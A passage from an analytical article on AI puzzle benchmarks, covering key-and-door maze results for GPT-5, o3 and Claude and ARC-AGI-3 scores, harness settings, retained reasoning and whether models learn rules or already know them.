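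At each turn, the model picks from a list of actions, such as taking an object or using a key on a door, instead of steering the agent square by square. A picture of a backpack shows which keys the agent holds. This removes most of the difficulty of walking and remembering. With one door, the model only has to take the key, use it and take the diamond.

The table gives the percentage of 100 episodes in which each model succeeded, judged against the shortest solution. "Answer only" means the model was asked for only the chosen option, "reasoning" means it was asked to write out its reasoning first, and "example" means the prompt included a solved example.

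| | Maze, 1 door | Maze, 2 doors | Maze, 3 doors | Decode Maze, 1 door | Decode Maze, 2 doors | Decode Maze, 3 doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, answer only | 97 | 43 | 11 | 95 | 47 | 24 |
| o3, answer only | 87 | 42 | 27 | 90 | 47 | 17 |
| o3, reasoning | 95 | 70 | 73 | 92 | 51 | 20 |
| o3, example | 89 | 77 | 79 | 96 | 59 | 18 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, answer only | 64 | 15 | 5 | 60 | 4 | 1 |
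| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, reasoning | 56 | 44 | 43 | 33 | 5 | 5 |
| People | 100 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random choice | 38 | 16 | 12 | 25 | 17 | 13 |

GPT-5 solved 43% of ordinary mazes with two doors and 11% of those with three, where it did no better than random choice. Compounding errors cannot explain this decline, because a model that handled each door correctly 97% of the time would solve about 94% of two-door mazes and 91% of three-door ones. With a second door, the model also has to choose which key to take first, and GPT-5 may have made the same wrong choice repeatedly.

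On Maze puzzles with three doors, o3's success rate rose from 27% when the prompt asked for only the answer to 73% when it asked for reasoning. With the reasoning prompt, o3 did about as well with three doors as with two. Its low "answer only" score was therefore not due to a limit on how many times it could repeat the step of fetching a key and opening a door. Ye and colleagues report that asking for reasoning made no substantial difference for o3, which is true of most tasks but not of Maze.

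In Decode Maze, neither change to the prompt helped much with three doors. When o3 answered directly, the unfamiliar colour rule made little difference. But with written reasoning, o3 solved 73% of ordinary three-door mazes and only 20% of those with the unfamiliar rule, and Claude-3.7-Sonnet had a similar gap. These results are consistent with written reasoning mainly helping the models apply a rule they already knew.

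But Decode Maze is also harder because the model has to read an extra panel and, in the one-door example, choose from three objects at the start instead of two. A control version could keep the panel and the extra objects but pair each key with a door of the same colour. The experimenter could also record which wrong keys the model picks. If they usually match the door's colour, prior knowledge is interfering, and if they are random, the model is more likely to be misreading the panel.

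GPT-5 and o3 both date from 2025, so the same caution about age applies to these scores.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, went further by withholding the rules. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games in which the player is told neither the goal nor what the controls do. The model receives a 64×64 grid of coloured squares after each action and has at most seven kinds of action. The games contain no words, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and the designers give keys as an example of what they left out.

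One of the public games, ls20, is nevertheless a key-and-door task. The player has to change a symbol until it matches a lock. The matching symbol serves as the key, since reaching the lock without it is useless. A player new to the game has to discover both that the symbol can change and that it has to match the lock.

Prior knowledge can hurt language models on key-and-door puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which reviews 160 recorded games by the two models from spring 2026, reports that GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. GPT-5.5 scored 0% on ls20. The diagnosis comes from a separate run that prompted the model to explain itself, because it did not return its reasoning in the standard tests. Both models often took a slight visual resemblance as proof that they were playing a familiar game, then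 wasted actions on rules that did not apply.

In another ARC Prize finding relevant to reuse, Opus 4.7 finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. The first-level result alone would have suggested that Opus had learned the game.

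### Scores that reward few actions

A game's score depends on how efficiently the model plays. For each completed level, it is based on

(human actions ÷ model's actions)²

with a cap on the reward for beating the human figure. A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last a third, so a model that completes only the first level at human speed scores 6.7%.

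In March 2026, GPT 5.4 scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 0.37%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* on the technology site The Decoder. A score of 0.26% is equivalent to finishing the first level of one game in every 26 at human speed and nothing else. The foundation's own paper gives slightly different scores, all below 1%, with Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%.

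Every game is solvable, but the average human score was below 100%. A game qualified if at least two of ten first-time players completed all of its levels. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Scores rose quickly after March. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, beating GPT-5.6 Sol's previous record of 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test and 99.9% on a second version that let it keep its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

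ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in the version that keeps earlier reasoning. Tufa Labs won a separate competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. Entrants design their systems for this benchmark, so that result is not directly comparable with the scores of general-purpose models.

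### A harness built on three games

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game and controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it can remember. Researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model write Python code to search its own history of moves. They worked with three public games, including ls20, and their system solved all three in about as many actions as people needed.

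The foundation then tried the harness on the rest of the public games, which the Duke researchers did not have access to when they built it. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation cites this contrast as evidence that success on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and The Decoder describes the 97.1% as a score on a known environment.

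However, TR87 is not one of the three games that the foundation names as the harness's targets. If the Duke researchers had not seen it, the 97.1% was a success on an unfamiliar game. The harness helped enormously in one game and not at all in another, but the two scores do not establish that familiarity made the difference. They do show that Opus 4.6 could perceive and control TR87 well enough to play it nearly perfectly, so its 0% without the harness was not due to poor vision.

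### Keeping earlier reasoning

OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per square, that limit holds about 42 pictures of the grid, while people take about 50 actions to complete a single late level of one public game.

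OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. In one game where no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels.

These changes let the model use what it had worked out on earlier moves, which is essential for reusing a step, without giving it any information about the games. Suppose a model playing ls20 works out on the first level that the symbol must match the lock. If the harness then deletes that reasoning and the model's notes omit the rule, the model has to discover the rule again on the second level. If it failed there, it would seem unable to transfer a sub-goal, even though the harness had deleted what it learned.

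The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5's official 30.2%. The comparison favours OpenAI because its figure comes from the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones ARC Prize uses for official scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 7.8% on the hidden ones. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings that any customer can use but still ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark.

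ARC Prize now publishes results from both kinds of test. Its standard harness lets the model choose which notes to carry forward, while its provider adapter keeps private reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on the hidden games at each reasoning level.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
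| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning set to "none", far above its score at the maximum setting with the standard harness. If "none" turns off all private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to retain, and the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come from something else, most likely a better record of earlier moves and replies. "Retained reasoning" is therefore probably too narrow a name for what helped.

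Oddly, Astra did worse in the standard column with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward, while a model on a low reasoning setting does some of this work in private, where it is not carried forward.

### Sub-goals in the notes

Astra's notes provide evidence about its sub-goals that is rarely available for other agents. In a game called s5i5, Astra wrote down a plan with three sub-goals: extend one mechanism, retract a second, and then shorten the first.

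A model's written explanation may not reflect what determines its actions. The standard harness, however, does not keep private reasoning between moves, so the model must either record a multi-move plan in its notes or work it out again from the record of the game. An experimenter could test whether the notes guide Astra's actions by swapping two steps in a note and checking whether it follows the new order. This would be more direct evidence than the final score.

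ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for navigating the maze, then others for fighting and predicting patrols. It kept these in separate files, so a researcher could check whether it reused the navigation program on later levels or wrote a new one each time.

### What the model may already know

The overall scores don't show how well a model plays ls20, because they average over games with many different rules, most of which may have nothing to do with keys or locks. ARC Prize's report on Astra gives no separate figure for ls20. A new model's success on the game would also be hard to interpret, because the game has been public since 2025 and people have published solutions and harnesses for it. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, like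 the stored list of actions in MountainCar.

The hidden games are better evidence because the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones and from each other. It also makes later levels harder by requiring players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. A model that completes nearly all of these games efficiently must be able to apply a rule from one level in a new arrangement. Astra's score of 99.9% is therefore strong evidence of reuse within a game, although the scores do not distinguish new combinations of steps from longer sequences of them.

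It is less clear how much Astra learned while playing. Models developed since the benchmark appeared may have trained on similar games, even if not on the hidden ones. The foundation found a sign of this with an earlier benchmark in the series, when Gemini 3 used the correct code for translating numbers into colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Tests of Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, also suggest this. The Decoder reports that in a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it cannot have learned them by playing. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

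Action counts could help separate prior knowledge from learning. With the provider adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It may have explored more efficiently, or it may have recognised the kind of game and had less to find out. The foundation has also estimated the minimum number of actions each level takes for someone who already understands the game. A model that comes close to this minimum on the first level probably already knew the rules. One that uses extra actions whenever a new rule appears, but few afterwards, is more likely to have learned the rule while playing.
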